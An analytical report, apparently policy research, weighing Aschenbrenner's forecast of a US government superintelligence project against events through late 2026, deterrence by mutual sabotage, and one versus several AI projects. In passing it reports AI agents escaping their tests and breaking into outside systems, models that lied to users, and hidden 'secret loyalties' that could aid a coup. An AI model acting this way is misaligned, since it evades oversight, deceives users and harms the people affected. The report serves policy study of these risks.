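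The companies choose and pay these auditors, an arrangement closer to a bank hiring an accountant than to the government overseeing a weapons plant. The accord gives the president no power to stop a training run. If an auditor reported a serious problem, the company's board would be left to deal with it, unless the White House found another law to use.

Aschenbrenner expected something a little like this. He pointed out that the laboratories had "voluntarily" made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and thought they might later merge in much the same way. The accord supports him on the method, since Trump got six rival companies to sign it without passing a law. But each company promised to watch its own models, through its own board and its own auditor. The companies were also still a long way from sharing one laboratory, since they worried that slowing down together would break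 the law. The industry had asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which Townhall's columnist called "dubious" and hoped the accord would put an end to.

### A new name and a new task force

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the order directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" as far as the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition of the new term. Experts told Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, that the term was more aspirational than accurate.

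The Pentagon's adoption of the term "Super Intelligence" does not by itself show that the Project Aschenbrenner forecast has begun. On November 13 the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's work on AI, promised to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure "decisive military superiority across every domain". But the office dates from 2021 and its existing programs continue as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). It manages the Maven Smart System and a data platform. The Marine Corps has told its staff that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one.

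On October 4 Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

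Clayton has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do. His group will also review how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents. It is to suggest ways to improve the government's response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) notes that the group will not be a research laboratory, and Eastern Eye adds that the administration does not present it as an ordinary regulator either.

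Trump's choice of Clayton is the best evidence in these months for Aschenbrenner's claim that national security officials would take over the subject. David Sacks, who had the job of AI adviser at the start of Trump's term, was an investor. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". But he has been intelligence director only since August, and he spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and financial regulator. That background would suit writing rules for large companies at least as well as running a weapons program.

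The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It will coordinate AI-related investigations and prosecutions and protect American technology from foreign states and criminals. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) by the law firm Bracewell. The firm thinks it is too soon to judge the task force's effect. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). He seems to have meant that private companies would stay in charge, though his words would also fit a state program that hired those innovators as contractors.

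### What the new Congress wants

A large state program would need money from Congress, and the November 2026 elections changed who controls Congress. Wiblin, a podcast host who favors stricter rules on AI, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of 100 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be very hard.

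The measures Wiblin expects both parties might support are all rules for private companies. Congress could require companies to protect their model weights before they train anything more powerful, tighten export controls, protect whistleblowers, and make companies report incidents. Aschenbrenner thought the demand for better security would lead to the Project almost by itself, but Wiblin lists security as a duty for companies. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights. Public proof of that would be the shock Aschenbrenner considered fairly likely to set off the Project, and it might change what Congress is willing to consider.

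Voters do not seem to want a crash program. Wiblin cites a poll in which 67 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. About four in five wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slowed development. A member of Congress would have a hard time asking these voters for trillions of dollars to speed AI up. Presenting public ownership as a way to restrain the companies, as Ackerman does, might work better, but restraint would be a reason to build superintelligence slowly or not at all.

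### The predictions against the record

The table lists the predictions about governments in Aschenbrenner's chapter, with the dates he gave. He didn't date some of them individually, but placed them before or during the Project, which he expected by 2027 or 2028.

| Prediction | When | Position in early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a frightening demonstration, such as hacking critical systems on its own | Before the Project | OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July 2026 | Partly met |
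| Investigators discover Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories | Before the Project | Suspicion, but no public proof | Not met |
| The mood in Washington turns somber | Around 2026 or 2027 | Alarm in both parties; Trump still resists tighter rules | Partly met |
| National security officials become heavily involved | 2026 to 2028 | The intelligence director leads AI policy; companies direct their own research | Partly met |
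| The leading laboratories merge | By 2027 or 2028 | They remain rivals | Not yet due |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | By 2027 or 2028 | About $5 billion from 20 agencies, for science | Not yet due |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign of it | Not yet due |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | During the Project | Japan has joined the Genesis Mission | Not yet due |
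| Some form of government AGI project exists | 2027 or 2028 | None announced | Not yet due |

The July attack only partly matches the forecast because Hugging Face, though important to AI developers, is not a power grid or a hospital system. Japan's $1 billion partnership with the Department of Energy is the closest thing to the forecast coalition. Aschenbrenner named Japan as a country to bring in, but he wanted its help in building superintelligence, which is not an aim of the Genesis Mission.

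The mood is the hardest part of the forecast to judge. Officials and voters are certainly worried. Townhall cites a September poll in which a majority wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, and another in which 63 percent thought the technology could destroy humanity. Aschenbrenner predicted this worry when few people in Washington discussed the subject. But he expected it to lead people to ask whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and in the autumn of 2026 they were mostly asking how to slow the companies down.

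The absence of a Project so far should change a forecast only a little. Suppose someone thought in 2024 that there was a 60 percent chance of a state program by the end of 2028, and that a fifth of this chance, or 12 points, fell before December 2026. Since no program has appeared, her estimate should now be

(0.60 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 55 percent.

The government may have a secret project. It could hide a small one in a national laboratory, but not one that took over enough of the companies' chips to do what Aschenbrenner describes.

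To meet Aschenbrenner's dates, the laboratories would have to merge, Congress would have to fund the project, and a few hundred researchers would have to move to a guarded site, all within about 25 months. He would answer that governments act late and then all at once, as in his examples of Covid and the atomic bomb. If he is right, 2026 resembles 1940, when someone judging the bomb's prospects by the uranium committee's progress would have been badly wrong.

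### Early stages or an alternative

At the end of 2026, the American government is a large customer of the AI companies, with a few weak powers to supervise them. It also funds scientists' use of AI. It has shown that it will threaten a company that defies it, but courts stopped it when it went too far. This falls short of soft nationalization, because the companies still decide what to train, whom to hire and, within the limits of export controls, whom to sell to.

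Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's forecast can treat all this as preparation. The Pentagon's planned spending on the Genesis Mission rises more than sixfold in one year, and the intelligence director now leads AI policy. The leading companies have become used to signing what the White House asks them to sign. After the next attack, Trump or his successor could make the voluntary audits compulsory, then replace the hired auditors with government inspectors, and finally give the inspectors a veto. No single step would look like a Manhattan Project, but a few years later the government might be directing the work.

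The same measures can also make a Project less likely, because they are other ways to solve the problems that Aschenbrenner thought required one. If auditors catch dangerous behavior, Congress forces companies to protect their weights, and prosecutors pursue people who steal or misuse models, officials will have fewer reasons to take over the research. The companies and agencies involved would also have a stake in keeping the arrangement.

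Much of the evidence fits both accounts equally well. One would expect a task force, an accord and a larger military budget whether a state program was two years away or never coming. More useful evidence comes from cases where the government could have moved toward a program and chose something else. It banned its own agencies from using Anthropic's models when it might have demanded them. It published the weights of AI models built for science. After the July attack, it let the companies keep control and pick their own auditors. These choices favor the second account, as does the public's wish to slow down.

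Officials made their decisions on AI through late 2026 without believing that any company was about to have a war-winning weapon. Aschenbrenner's forecast is about what the same officials would do once they believed it, and nothing that happened in 2026 convinced them.

Clayton's report could provide better evidence early in 2027. If he recommended a federal director for the largest training runs, or money to build government data centers for them, that would strongly support Aschenbrenner's forecast, because little in the task force's published instructions points that way. If he instead recommended better incident reporting and stricter audits, that would count only slightly against the forecast, because almost any task force with the same instructions would do so, including one whose members expected a state program by 2028.

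## Whether a state race would provoke sabotage, theft or war

If American officials decided that superintelligence would win the next war, Chinese officials could reach the same view at about the same time. Advocates of a state program want one because they could not accept China getting superintelligence first. The Chinese government would presumably be just as unwilling to let the United States get there first, and it could try to steal the system or sabotage the project before the Americans finished.

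Katzke and Futerman begin their case against racing with the risk of war. They adopt the racers' assumptions, above all that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, without claiming that these are true. A reader who doubts that advantage can therefore dismiss their warning about war, but has also given up the main reason to race.

### Steal it or stop it

Nuclear-armed states leave each other alone largely because each could still hit back after a surprise attack. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union promised in a joint statement to remove the incentives for a first strike, partly by favoring weapons that would survive one. Chinese strategists likewise write about keeping both sides vulnerable. Superintelligence would end this arrangement if it could find submarines and shoot down missiles, as Aschenbrenner expects. If Chinese leaders saw that after a certain date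 they could no longer defend themselves, they would have a reason to act before then, even if they did not suspect the United States of wanting a war.

Americans have given China grounds to worry. Katzke and Futerman quote an October 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei wanted democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". Cameron Stanley promised decisive superiority in every domain at the renaming of the Pentagon's AI office. He was talking about fairly ordinary military software, but a Chinese analyst could reasonably take him literally.

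If the United States started a program and Chinese spies got inside, China would obtain the research, and perhaps the model weights, for a tiny fraction of their cost and keep pace. If American security kept the spies out, China would fall behind in something it could not copy, which would give it a reason to attack the data centers and chip factories. It would have to attack early, because by assumption nobody could resist the finished system.

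Katzke and Futerman add that better security has drawbacks. Constant surveillance might deter the researchers the program needs most, and gathering everything at one guarded site makes the program easier to destroy in a single strike. Aschenbrenner's Project would be vulnerable to such a strike because its core team would work in one secure location.

They think China's leaders might gamble on a limited attack, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few low-yield nuclear weapons, in the hope that Washington would limit its response too. They do not expect China to begin with an all-out nuclear war, which would be as bad for China as losing the race. Having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, since the attacker would expect a milder reply.

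Spies seldom succeed or fail completely. Chinese spies might copy the weights while China still lacked the chips to use them fully. Chinese leaders would then know how dangerous the American program was and still be behind in the race. This situation seems worse for the United States than either outcome in the original dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman could have given it more attention.

### Three ways to race without a war

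Katzke and Futerman allow that the United States could race safely if China had not recognized what superintelligence meant. But they say the United States would then have no reason to race, since it races only out of fear that China will. This overlooks other motives. An American official might want a program because China could recognize this later, or because she agrees with Aschenbrenner that private companies should not hold such power. She would think the best time to start was while China was inattentive. But a program using a large share of the country's chips would get China's attention, so she would have to finish before Chinese leaders worked out what it was for.

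The United States could also race safely if it kept its progress secret. Katzke and Futerman think China could follow the program through its electricity use, construction sites, suppliers and the movements of its researchers. They are surely right that China could find the buildings, but their purpose is easier to hide. A government that wanted to hide it would leave the companies as they were and quietly buy time on their machines, without merging the laboratories or moving famous scientists to a remote site. The safest secret program would therefore look very little like the Manhattan Project.

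China might also hold back if its leaders thought they were going to win. Katzke and Futerman answer that this requires a dangerously close race, in which neither side has time for safety, but Chinese leaders could believe they were winning while they were well behind. In 2026, some Chinese commentators already thought that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared defeat. American planners could not rely on such a mistake, since one well-placed spy could correct it.

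### A war game about the race

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game called Intelligence Rising as evidence that a country might really attack. Players act as governments and AI companies, and decide over several rounds what to develop and how to treat one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the game's facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players compete for "radically transformative AI", which is roughly as important in the game as superintelligence is in this report.

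In several of these games, players who were losing the race attacked the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that no treaty had settled how other countries would keep their independence once the leader used its AI, so countries not allied with the leader could see the AI as a threat to their existence. If this explanation is right, a government that intended to race could reduce the risk of attack by negotiating guarantees of independence beforehand.

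The game is weak evidence of how often a runner-up would attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the runner-up attacked in "quite a few games" and, elsewhere, "often", but they give no count. Katzke and Futerman restate this as "regularly". Some of the people reporting the results also designed the game, and their expectations may have shaped its rules. Losing players have little to gain from doing nothing, and their missiles kill no one. The game does show that people who spend a few hours in the runner-up's position can find an attack reasonable. A real government would have far more to lose and would have advisers to point that out.

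### Mutual sabotage as a deterrent

If a rival's attack is likely enough, the threat of it might stop the race from starting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposal on this idea, and that proposal has become the best-known alternative to a state program. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher. His coauthors had done as much as anyone to promote the contest with China, Eric Schmidt through the national commission on AI and Alexandr Wang as head of Scale AI, which was behind the "AI war" advertisement. Two months after the advertisement appeared, the three argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. In their view, its advocates assume that rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or a serious chance of extinction, without trying to prevent it.

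They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, a country that launched a nuclear attack would suffer one in return. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival making a bid for sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project before it could succeed, starting with covert interference and escalating, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centers. Since every capable state would expect this, none would gain by making the bid. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes the proposal but does not count it as a form of racing, because each side would be slowing the other down.

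Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates two claims that critics had run together. One is a forecast that rivals will sabotage each other's projects whether or not anybody plans for it. The other is a recommendation that governments should make such a standoff more stable, because it is the safest way to get through the period. He breaks the forecast into three steps and gives each a probability:

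| Step, if the United States pursues superintelligence alone | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the project succeeds | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent. Most discussion of the proposal has focused on that figure or one like it, but the same estimates also imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. Some of those cases would be fairly harmless, with engineers rebuilding in bunkers and diplomats protesting. Others would lead to the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that even people who find MAIM plausible should not be reassured by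 it.

Stronger security makes the problem worse in a way that Aschenbrenner did not consider. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten to stop them only with ballistic missiles, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. By the same reasoning, Delaney concludes that people who want MAIM to work should build data centers far from cities and military bases, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should also deliberately stop short of the best possible cybersecurity, so that a rival can see what is going on and interfere easily. Aschenbrenner wants the reverse, which is reasonable given his assumptions about theft.

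Hendrycks has continued to defend the proposal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the impulse to sabotage a threatening project exists anyway, and that the right measures can turn it into deterrence. If the paper is right about the impulse, showing that sabotage is dangerous does not show that anyone can avoid it. Critics would also need to describe another arrangement that Beijing and Washington would accept.

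### What a rival can see

Threats and treaties both require each country to know roughly what the other is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) lists several reasons why the countries might not know this. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that cost far less to develop than competing American models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Work is also spread over many companies and sites, and may advance in bursts too quick for analysts to interpret.

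Analysts could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and recommend sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might miss a new model design and learn about it too late. The article also describes a spiral in which each side's fear of an imminent attack leads it to try to attack first. Spying would give warning, but it also creates a risk of theft, because an agent close enough to judge a rival's progress is close enough to steal its work.

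A cyberattack that no government ordered could also be mistaken for sabotage. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any government telling them to. If an American laboratory's agents did the same to a Chinese data center during a tense month, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether it was an accident or the start of a sabotage campaign. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could help, provided it is staffed.

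Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspections than this suggests. They draw on two studies of why arms-control treaties are rare even though arms races are expensive. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also tends to reveal secrets that an enemy could use. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military uses look like their civilian ones. Ordinary AI has both features, and Katzke and Futerman accept that no treaty could control it.

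They think a superintelligence project is different. It would need the largest data centers, full of chips that inspectors can recognize, and satellites would detect the construction. No business or army would depend on the system until it was finished. A country could keep its other secrets by training its largest models in separate buildings from the computers that run its military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could supply more evidence. In a footnote they concede that all this would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or do it with far less computation.

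Other states can infer a big training run from a big data center, but they can learn little from it about what the run is for. Delaney points out that useful AI does not become superintelligence at any one moment. Even AI that improves itself would arrive gradually, as engineers handed over more of their work to it. A government could expand its computing sites and training runs in small steps, none of which would justify an attack or a complaint under a treaty.

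A treaty could get around this by limiting the size of training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then have to measure a run but not guess at anyone's intentions. Epoch AI's hypothetical national run was about 500 times larger than the largest run known in mid-2025. If the largest commercial runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach that size around the start of 2030. A limit at that level would stop only a state program at first, but once commercial runs reached it, it would also stop Google and Alibaba from making their next product. The treaty would then limit civilian AI, which Katzke and Futerman thought no treaty could do.

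Their partial answer is that slow, smooth progress would give nobody a decisive advantage, so gaps in the treaty would hardly matter. Smooth but fast progress is the hard case, because a few months would be enough to open a huge lead even though no week looked very different from the one before. Delaney thinks a transition lasting between several months and a few years would probably give China time to notice and respond. That may be so, but noticing a trend is easier than agreeing on when it has gone too far.

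Some of his counterarguments help with this. NATO has never told Russia exactly what a stray drone must do before someone shoots it down, and Russia is probably more careful as a result. A rival could also show its limits by acting on them, starting with a small cyberattack and leaving time to negotiate before doing anything worse. Vague limits like these might be enough to deter, but they are less useful for a treaty, which needs a rule that both sides can check.

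### How the racers can answer

Supporters of a race can argue that China would not dare to attack. No state has openly bombed a nuclear-armed rival to stop a weapons project. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Data centers also serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces, so an attack on one might look like an attack on the whole country. Washington could further discourage an attack by threatening severe retaliation.

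How much this reassures depends on the kind of attack. Suppose Chinese leaders see a chance b that the American project will leave them at Washington's mercy. An attack would halve that chance, but it would bring a chance w of all-out war, which they consider equally bad. Attacking leaves them with a total risk of w + (1 − w)b/2, which is lower than b whenever

b > 2w / (1 + w).

If missile strikes carried a 20 percent chance of all-out war, only leaders who thought subjection was more than 33 percent likely would order them. If a covert cyberattack carried a 2 percent chance, anything over 4 percent would be enough. These numbers are invented, and a cyberattack would probably do less damage than a missile, but fear of escalation clearly does more to prevent bombing than hacking. Hardening data centers against cyberattack would remove the less risky option. Leaders who moderately feared subjection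 would then do nothing, while those who strongly feared it would be left with missiles. An American official could reasonably prefer hardening if she was confident that China's leaders were not very frightened.

Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. China's official plans, which emphasize applications, fit this. A rival that does not expect superintelligence has no reason to start a war over it. Delaney puts the first step at 70 percent rather than higher because of his own doubts on this point. But he expects Chinese leaders to become more aware of the possibility of superintelligence as AI becomes more capable, with awareness growing fastest in the years when an American program would be getting close.

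Even leaders who were convinced might think they could catch up by copying, or that no AI could disable all their nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks the second belief would have some basis. Military planners can keep missile launch systems off any outside network, and a plan to disable an entire arsenal with tiny drones would probably miss some warheads, possibly dozens. But an American who makes this reply concedes that superintelligence might not be decisive, which greatly weakens the case for a crash program.

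Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to be clearly ahead before they offer China a deal. A wide lead might discourage an attack if it had already produced better defenses. This is most plausible if AI improves step by step, because the leader could use each generation of systems to protect its networks and intercept missiles. By the time superintelligence was near, a rival might have no good way to stop it. But Chinese leaders could foresee this too, and with each improvement in American defenses they would expect an attack to be harder next year than now. If the lead was wide and still growing, the risk of attack would therefore be highest partway through the buildup of defenses and lowest at the end.

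The United States could make the middle less dangerous by giving China less to fear. Delaney observes that a country able to defeat anyone might still not want to, since a campaign against China would divert resources from its own rapid growth and reduce its trade, and a few surviving warheads would put American cities at risk. China would have trouble relying on that restraint, because the usual pressures on a great power would no longer apply to the United States. Delaney raises the possibility that the government could write a rule into its AI models so that they refused to help overthrow a foreign government and blocked any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to accept such a tight constraint. Chinese officials would also need to check that the rule was in the version that mattered, which would require the United States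 to let them examine its most closely guarded model.

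## Whether one state program would be safer than several private companies

Whether a state program is likely is a separate question from whether it would be safer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) mostly sets the forecast aside and asks what would change if one project replaced several companies. It defines one project as a single organization doing all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Creating one would require the US government to merge the companies or shut down all but one.

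*Should there be just one western AGI project* calls itself a rough research note. It says it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good, and guesses that it would be bad on balance because it would put so much power in one place. Critics answered at length when the note was posted on a discussion forum, and some of their objections are better than its arguments.

### Guarding the weights

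A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could expect the best protection the government has. One critic put numbers on the difference. Suppose hackers have a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from a national project. If three companies hold similar models instead, the hackers must divide their effort, and their chance against each company falls to 33 percent. Their chance of succeeding somewhere is still

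1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70 percent.

On these assumptions, three companies would be as safe as one project only if the hackers had about a 21 percent chance of succeeding against each company.

The critic admitted making up the numbers. The formula also assumes that the three companies' defenses are independent and their models equally good. If one company is a year ahead, thieves want its file most, and the other two companies add much less to the danger.

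The government could also protect several companies at once, as it already does with weapons makers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help, but companies could receive that help without merging. In the forum discussion, a defender of the note expected that the government could protect two to five projects at the fourth level of a five-level security scale, and perhaps at the fifth. The defender added that a national effort to beat China might employ far more people than the companies do. If a project with 1,000 staff replaced three laboratories with 100 each, foreign agents would have more people to try to recruit.

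Forethought also worries that a national project would make China try harder and sooner to steal the model weights. A critic objected that a model of a given ability is worth the same to a thief whoever built it. That is true, but Chinese leaders have to guess how valuable the model is, and an American decision to pool everything into one project would be strong evidence that it is very valuable.

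If a single project is harder to steal from but a more tempting target, it would deter weaker thieves, such as small states and criminal groups, more than China, which has the skill to keep trying. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, because he wants a state program chiefly to keep the model weights from China.

Both AI companies and the US government have had serious security failures. According to *AI #190*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, in October 2026 OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical listening device. Soviet spies worked inside Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project. The US government is good at guarding bombs but much worse at guarding files. In 2015 it discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the background-check files of more than 20 million people. The closest parallel to stolen model weights is a hacking tool that leaked from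 the National Security Agency, which North Korean hackers used in a 2017 attack that disrupted British hospitals.

### Competition and care

Merging the companies would end the race between them, and in a simple model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams usually meant less danger. Forethought expects a smaller benefit because teams inside one project would still compete for chips and promotion, and regulators could restrain several companies without merging them. Companies may also compete to look responsible. They can publish safety research, examine one another's systems, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

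In 2025 a critic returned to the discussion and noted that several companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and that many customers, including the critic, had switched to those models because they were more capable. The defender agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers, but only weak evidence, because a government project would probably be no better by default. The defender had also become more worried about races between projects, and now thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six. Someone who accepts this would want fewer companies than there are today, but would still oppose a single program.

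The race with China is harder to judge. Forethought reasons that a larger American lead would make the United States safer, because a country that is far ahead can slow down at the dangerous moment. Pooling chips would add about a year to the lead, on Epoch AI's figures. But merging rival laboratories takes time, and China might respond by pooling its own chips, so a program could easily fail to widen the lead. As an invented example, suppose American companies lead by nine months, pooling adds twelve, the merger sets them back six, and China's response recovers eight. The lead would shrink to seven months. Forethought adds that a government that had justified its program by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to use any lead for safety.

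Some critics thought centralizing would slow AI down a great deal, and they welcomed that. One cited nuclear fusion, saying that many small teams were learning quickly in the 1960s until advocates of one large reactor design won most of the government money, and progress slowed for half a century. Others replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics. The note treats lost speed as a drawback because it shrinks the lead over China, while the critics saw it as a benefit because it gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI. The defender answered that bureaucracy slows everything, including safety research, and makes people less competent, so a muddled program might take three years to do what a company does in two and be no more careful.

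Deadlines and fear of foreign rivals can also push a state monopoly to cut corners on safety, as competition can push private companies. In January 1986, NASA was the only American organization that sent people into space. The night before a launch, engineers at one of its contractors warned that rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* could fail in the cold. Managers approved the launch anyway, and seven astronauts died. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Manhattan Project's scientists went ahead with their first test although they thought there was some small risk of igniting the atmosphere.

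### One attempt or several

The most serious objection to Forethought's note is that more projects make a loss of control more likely. A critic compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn of safe and dangerous balls. Every extra project means more draws, and a single dangerous system might be enough for a catastrophe. If each project had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one did so would be 14 percent with three projects and 26 percent with six.

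Centralizing might not reduce the number of times someone risks losing control of an AI, however, because one project would train many models. A program that built six generations of AI in a hurry could run as much risk as six companies that built one each. Each model might also be riskier. If fear of China raised a national program's chance of losing control from 5 to 15 percent, the program would be slightly more dangerous than three companies that each had a 5 percent chance. The critic wanted a slower project that would examine each system closely, use the safe ones for safety research, and build another only when its staff were confident.

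The note's defender replied that one good project might make the others safer. A responsible company could discover a reliable method of control and share it, or publish convincing evidence that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. The critic put the chance that a shared method would meaningfully change the risk at 75 percent, compared with 30 percent for convincing evidence and 20 percent for sharing good safety practices. But the critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors, and had seen little sign of it.

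They also disagreed about whether a world with five projects, two of which have learned to control their AI, is better than a world with a single project that has a two-in-five chance of learning how. The defender thought it was, because safe systems would certainly exist and could help resist the dangerous ones. The critic thought the safe systems would lose, because humans die easily, a threat against a few families might be enough to extort control, and engineered pandemics are easier to start than to stop.

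The better arrangement therefore depends on whether people with good AI can hold off attackers with bad AI. The defender thought they could for the next few years, but might not be able to once AI could design weapons that could end the world. If so, it would make sense to have several companies now and far fewer later. A government that wanted this would have to recognize when the change had come, and would probably face companies much richer than today's.

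### Agents that got out in 2026

In 2026, private companies' AI agents entered outside systems without authorization. The July attack on Hugging Face reflects badly on private companies' competence, because the people who knew OpenAI's agents best were wrong about what the agents could reach.

A state program might well have contained the agents that escaped from their tests. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that its data centers would have no connection to outside networks, so the agents would still have been inside the building. A company that serves customers over the internet can't isolate all its machines, but it could run its most dangerous tests on isolated ones, and a regulator could require it to.

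In other respects the state would have started with the same disadvantages. It would have hired the same researchers, who would have brought the same methods and the same mistaken ideas about what the agents could do. Governments also lose track of dangerous things they understand much better than AI. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing they were on board, and nobody noticed they were missing for about a day and a half. Defense Secretary Robert Gates later forced out the Air Force's two top leaders, partly because of that episode, whereas no outsider had the power to force out OpenAI's leaders.

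Secrecy would have made a state program worse at learning from the same mistake. The victim in July was an outside company with no reason to keep quiet, and within three months the incident had helped produce an accord among six AI companies. A classified program might have reported the same escape to a few officials, in a document that other developers never saw.

### Who would control the program

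Forethought's main reason for opposing a single project is political. Today a company that misbehaves has rivals with the expertise to notice and a motive to tell everyone. Merging the companies would remove those rivals. The project would also have no competitive reason to sell its best systems, so people outside it would have much weaker AI than people inside. It would also be closer to the president, who can give one project far more attention than five.

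The authors also think that a single project would make a coup easier, partly because its staff could more easily give AI systems "secret loyalties", which are hidden biases toward the interests of their developers or some small group. An AI that advised generals or ran drones might favor that group in a crisis. With several companies, outsiders would be more likely to find the bias. The authors concede that fierce competition could also make the bias harder to find, because a chief executive in a hurry can more easily justify skipping the checks that would expose it.

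Aschenbrenner answers that courts, Congress and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. These checks work because a president needs many people to cooperate. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and much of the military. A president with such systems would depend on fewer people who might refuse. The Manhattan Project is not a reassuring precedent for oversight either, because Harry Truman was not briefed on it until Roosevelt died and he became president.

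*AI centralization and the One Ring* makes the same case by analogy with Tolkien's novel, in which the ring corrupts those who want to use its power, whatever their intentions. The essay is deliberately one-sided, but it acknowledges that high safety standards may be harder to establish with many developers than with one.

Better design could reduce the danger. In one version Forethought describes, the project would only pre-train models and test their safety, and private companies would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could forbid the project to lobby, advertise or invest in news media. But a government could repeal these rules more easily than it could bring back competitors it had abolished. Forethought's researchers had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own limits.

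There may not be several companies for long, however, if most cannot afford the training. Forethought expects the market to support at least two as long as AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, since two companies could then split the revenue and both cover their costs. If one still pulled far ahead, the government could make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. A state strong enough to enforce that against the richest company in the world would itself be alarmingly powerful, even without an AI laboratory.

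Whether centralizing seems worthwhile depends on how likely people think loss of control is. If centralizing cut that risk by 30 percent but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2 to 6 percent, it would do more harm than good for someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10 percent, because that risk would fall by only 3 percentage points while the risk of dictatorship rose by 4. For someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50 percent, it would fall by 15 points. Forethought's researchers put the risk below 10 percent, and say that many others put it higher. They also doubt that centralizing would reduce it by much, since China would probably respond by speeding up.

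### A program that could stop

Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements. A participant in the forum discussion concluded that experts should prepare a good design for a state program even if they oppose one. In the participant's view, the president and a few advisers will decide whether to centralize, but they will leave the details to people lower down, who have more time to listen.

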